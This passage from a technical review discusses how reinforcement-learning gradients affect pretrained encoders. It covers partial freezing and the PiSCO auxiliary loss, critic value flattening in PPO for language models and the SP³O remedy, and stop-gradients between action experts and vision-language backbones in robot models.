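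Freezing the encoder worked well in Habitat. It was no better than training an encoder from scratch in walker_run, and much worse in MSR Jump. Fine-tuning gave reasonable results everywhere, but the best learning rate found in Habitat was 10⁻⁶, the smallest value tried, so the encoder hardly changed. Arnold and Sha suspect that the agent's gradients were too noisy to improve an encoder for such complex images.

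The agent failed in MSR Jump even though its frozen encoder captured the information it needed. The best policy is to jump when the block is exactly 14 pixels from the obstacle and otherwise move right. Linear probes on the frozen encoder identified the best action every time and estimated the distance with a mean squared error of 0.94, compared with 0.79 after fine-tuning. The agent's policy head was also linear, so weights for near-perfect play existed, but PPO did not find them in the training time allowed.

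Fine-tuning made those weights easier to find. For each state, Arnold and Sha measured the share of its five nearest neighbours in feature space that had the same best action. This share averaged 82.98% for a random encoder, 91.41% for the pretrained one and 98.75% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned features also gave more accurate actions when the researchers rotated the images by up to 12 degrees. This advantage may be partly because only the fine-tuned encoder had trained on the new obstacle positions.

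### Which layers need to change

Arnold and Sha probed each layer for action values to find out where fine-tuning mattered. They collected 10,000 state-action pairs from a fine-tuned agent and trained a small network to estimate the value of each pair. They then compressed each layer's features to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and fitted a linear model to predict the estimated values from them.

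The early layers of the pretrained and fine-tuned encoders predicted action values about equally well, and both did much better than a random encoder. In later layers, predictions stopped improving for the pretrained encoder but kept improving for the fine-tuned one. Arnold and Sha then tested whether the early layers needed fine-tuning by freezing the encoder up to a chosen layer and training the rest.

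| Task | Encoder | Layers frozen without loss |
|---|---|---|
| MSR Jump | Three convolutional layers and one linear layer | All three convolutional layers |
| walker_run | Four convolutional layers | First two |
| Habitat, Gibson scenes | ConvNeXt, a large convolutional network | Up to the eighth |
| Habitat, Matterport3D scenes | ConvNeXt | Up to the seventh |

In walker_run, the agent learned faster with the first two layers frozen than with only the first frozen, so value gradients can slow an agent by changing layers that already work. Freezing the third and fourth layers as well made performance worse.

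Partial freezing helped most in Habitat, where it clearly beat both full freezing and full fine-tuning. With the early layers frozen, the remaining layers could be trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the rate chosen for fine-tuning the whole encoder.

The probe was less reliable in Habitat. It needed about 600 components per layer, and with many more, the pretrained features did little better than random ones. Arnold and Sha also chose the layer with the lowest probe error without comparing it to a fine-tuned encoder. The better navigation results show that freezing those layers worked, but not that the probe had found the exact boundary between general and task-specific features.

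Early layers also have to be pretrained on suitable images. On the control tasks, agents learned much more slowly with the large encoder pretrained on photographs than with the small encoder pretrained on images of the same robot. ATC's frozen encoders had likewise transferred better between similar robots than between Atari games.

### A self-supervised loss that uses the policy

Arnold and Sha's auxiliary loss, PiSCO, trains the encoder so that two altered copies of an image lead to the same choice of action. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the features of the two copies, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the same features after a small extra network. The loss is

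$$L_{\text{PiSCO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{sg}(\pi(\cdot|z_1))\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|p_2)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{sg}(\pi(\cdot|z_2))\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|p_1)\big]$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ is a stop-gradient. The KL terms measure how much the action probabilities differ.

Suppose $z_1 = (1, 0)$ and $p_2 = (1, 3)$, and the policy head uses only the first feature. Both vectors then give the same action probabilities, so the first KL term in PiSCO's loss is zero. SimSiam's loss compares the vectors themselves, and because their cosine similarity is only 0.32, it would push them closer together. PiSCO lets the encoder keep any difference that doesn't affect the policy.

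PiSCO's loss contains no reward, but it depends on a policy that learned from reward. Its gradient passes through the policy head into the encoder, which lets the policy shape the encoder's features. This matters especially in the control tasks, where the agent is based on DrQ-v2 and blocks the policy loss's gradient before it reaches the encoder. Without PiSCO, only the value loss would train the features in those tasks.

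With the same early layers frozen, adding PiSCO gave better results than fine-tuning on the agent's own losses alone. Agents learned faster in MSR Jump and reached higher final scores in the control tasks and Habitat. Arnold and Sha report these comparisons only as learning curves, averaged over five runs. In walker_run and a hopping task, SimSiam usually improved results less than PiSCO did, and CURL's contrastive loss did not improve them. The base agent already used image augmentation, which accounted for most of CURL's gain in earlier tests.

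PiSCO performed only slightly better than DrQ-v2 when the whole encoder was trained from scratch. It was most useful for adapting the later layers of a pretrained encoder.

### Actors and critics in language models

PPO can also train a pretrained language model to reason. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the reward often comes only when the answer is complete. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the critic is typically a second full-sized language model. *T1* (2026), for example, trains an actor and a critic with 122 billion parameters each. The survey also finds that language-model critics only reduce noise in the policy gradient, so the extra gradient that Ni and colleagues identified in SAC does not arise.

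Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, examined what the value loss does to such a critic. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They estimated the true value at a point in a response by generating 128 to 256 continuations from it and calculating the fraction that reached a correct answer. This fraction often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions hardly changed. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. Two other papers, *TPPO* (2026) and *Hista and Numca* (2026), also found that PPO critics fail to follow changes in value within a response.

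The actor and critic in this experiment have separate weights and learning rates, and the critic trains alone for the first 20 batches. The paper doesn't specify the critic's starting weights. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025), which uses much smaller models, the critic starts as a copy of the policy with a new output layer, but the two networks don't share weights during training.

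Li and colleagues plotted the hidden states of both networks as they processed the same response. The critic's states stayed in a compact region, which the plot shows at twice the actor's scale. This is likely because the actor has to predict a different token at each position, whereas the critic's target is always the same final reward. The difference between the networks resembles the specialisation that Garcin and colleagues found in actors and critics trained from scratch. But the plot covers a single response and doesn't include the original pretrained model, so it can't show how much either loss changed the hidden states.

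### Why similar hidden states waste value gradients

Neighbouring positions in a response differ by one token, and the critic's hidden states at these positions are very similar. If the value head computes $V = w^\top h$ from a hidden state $h$, and $R$ is the final reward, the gradient for the head's weights is

$$\nabla_w (V-R)^2 = 2(V-R)\,h$$

Two similar hidden states produce gradients in nearly the same direction if both predictions are too high or both are too low.

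Suppose two neighbouring positions have hidden states (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.2), the critic predicts 0.4 and 0.5, and the answer is correct. The gradients are (−1.2, −0.12) and (−1.0, −0.2), with a cosine similarity above 0.99. A descent step of size 0.1 using the first gradient alone raises both predictions by about 0.12. Training on the second position then makes much the same update, and neither update helps the critic tell the positions apart.

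In measurements of the full critic, gradients became less similar as positions got further apart. The argument that gradients are redundant depends on similarity between positions inside the critic and does not involve the actor's hidden states.

Li and colleagues identify a second pressure towards flat predictions. If $v_t$ is the prediction at position $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average over a response of $T$ tokens, the value loss splits into two parts:

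$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The second part penalises any variation in the predictions within the response. For a correct answer, predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 give a loss of 0.34, while predicting 0.5 twice gives 0.25.

Averaged over enough responses, squared error is lowest when the critic predicts the true success rate at every position, so flat predictions are not the best solution overall. The penalty can flatten predictions only when the critic can't learn the differences between positions, either because it has too little data or because it generalises too broadly between them.

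### Training the critic on fewer positions

The proposed remedy, SP³O, applies the value loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, and also at 95% in long responses. It leaves the actor's loss and the reward unchanged. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% with ordinary PPO to 45.6% with SP³O for the four-billion-parameter model, and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an eight-billion-parameter version.

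The critic's hidden states also became more varied. Their median effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary within a response, rose from 4.33 to 5.63. The form of the value loss had not changed, so applying it at fewer positions was enough to alter a large pretrained network's features. Without a figure for the model before training, it is unclear whether ordinary PPO had reduced this variety or SP³O had increased it.

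One ablation fits the explanation poorly. Training on three randomly chosen positions gave 36.6% accuracy, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random positions in a response of thousands of tokens are usually far apart, so they should avoid most of the redundancy too. Reliably covering the later part of the response may matter more. Adding the position at 95% cut the rate of repetitive text from 18.3% to 1.1%, but raised accuracy by only 1.5 points.

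### Value heads on the policy's own network

A value head on the actor's network removes the need for a second large model, but designers must then decide whether the value loss should train that network. *ADAPT* (2026), a navigation agent that uses sound and depth, blocks the value loss's gradient, so only the policy loss trains its shared backbone.

Other recent designs also reuse the actor's features without testing the gradient's effect separately. In *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026), a small critic takes a language model's features from the same forward pass as input, but every version shares these features in the same way. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates values from the actor's internal states. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the same value head with and without a stop-gradient.

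The nearest comparison comes from vision-language-action models, which adapt a pretrained vision-language model to control a robot. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) trained such a model with PPO and attached a small value head to its transformer. Giving the critic its own transformer produced similar rewards, but training took 35% longer and used 83% more memory. Letting the value loss train the shared transformer, which is the default, did not noticeably harm the policy. Each version had only two runs. *π_RL* (2025) also shares a network between actor and critic to save memory.

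### Insulating a robot model from its action module

Gradients from a new policy module can also disrupt a pretrained network when training involves no reward. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) studied a robot model that combines a pretrained vision-language backbone, which processes images and instructions, with a smaller transformer called the action expert. The expert starts from random weights and learns to produce continuous movements by recovering recorded actions from noisy versions of them. Because this loss imitates demonstrations, the experiment shows what a policy-side gradient can do to existing features, but not what a reward gradient would do.

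The action expert reads the backbone through attention. Its queries $Q_a$ are compared with the backbone's keys $K_b$, and the resulting weights determine how much of each backbone value vector $V_b$ it receives. (These vectors have nothing to do with estimates of reward.) Driess and colleagues put stop-gradients on both:

$$\text{scores} = Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b)^\top, \qquad \text{output} = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a$$

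where $P_{ab}$ and $P_{aa}$ are the attention weights on the backbone and on the expert itself. The backbone still learns about movement, because a separate loss trains it to predict the same actions as discrete tokens. It also trains on ordinary image and language tasks.

Freezing the backbone completely gave 0% performance, so its pretrained features were not enough for control. Letting the expert's gradients into the backbone made the robot worse at following instructions in a task of putting household items in a drawer. Driess and colleagues attribute this to interference from the expert's random starting weights.

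Adding image and language tasks to the backbone's training also helped protect it. In some tests, a backbone trained this way could follow instructions well even when it received the expert's gradients. An earlier model, π₀, needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance, but it also lacked the action tokens and the image and language data, so the difference can't be attributed to the stop-gradient alone.

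### Letting the gradient through

Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, separated the effects of the stop-gradient and the action tokens by training models with and without each. They kept the image and language data in every version. The table shows average progress along a route in simulated driving and average progress on three simulated manipulation tasks. These models also learned by imitation.

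| Test | Tokens, gradient blocked | Tokens, gradient allowed | No tokens, gradient blocked | No tokens, gradient allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 60.0% | 70.3% | 42.5% | 60.1% |
| Manipulation, π₀.₅ design | 19.5% | 30.7% | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| Manipulation, MolmoAct2 design | 22.0% | 24.3% | 14.5% | 36.5% |

Letting the gradient reach the backbone helped in all six comparisons, and it helped most when the backbone had no action tokens to learn from. Blocking the gradient in that case removed the only loss that taught the backbone about future actions. All versions of a model learned from recorded demonstrations, so differences in data collection can't explain the results as they might in reinforcement learning. But each version was trained only once.

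The gradient did not clearly damage the backbone's language ability either. The driving model writes a short explanation of its intended manoeuvre before acting. When both models had action tokens, an automatic judge accepted 64.7% of explanations with the gradient blocked and 64.9% with it allowed. Training on image and language data may have protected the backbone, as Driess and colleagues had intended the stop-gradient to do.

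Hancock and colleagues also trained the action expert for 100,000 steps on a frozen backbone before letting its gradient reach the backbone. This should have helped if random starting weights were the main cause of the damage. But driving progress with tokens was 62.5%, lower than the 70.3% from training both parts together from the start, and progress without tokens hardly changed. The version that started with a frozen backbone had fewer steps of joint training, which may explain some of the difference.

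Blocking the gradient was also harmless in some conditions. When the backbone first trained alone with action tokens, driving progress was 64.8% with the gradient blocked and 64.6% with it allowed. Models trained in stages with tokens had more at-fault collisions when the gradient was allowed, even where they travelled as far as or farther than models with it blocked.

*TEMPO* (2026) uses a similar separation in a robot model that learns from reward. A critic trains the action expert through the expert's chosen actions, and a stop-gradient confines the update to the expert. The vision-language backbone stays frozen, so reward gradients cannot damage it, but this design does not test whether they would if they reached it.
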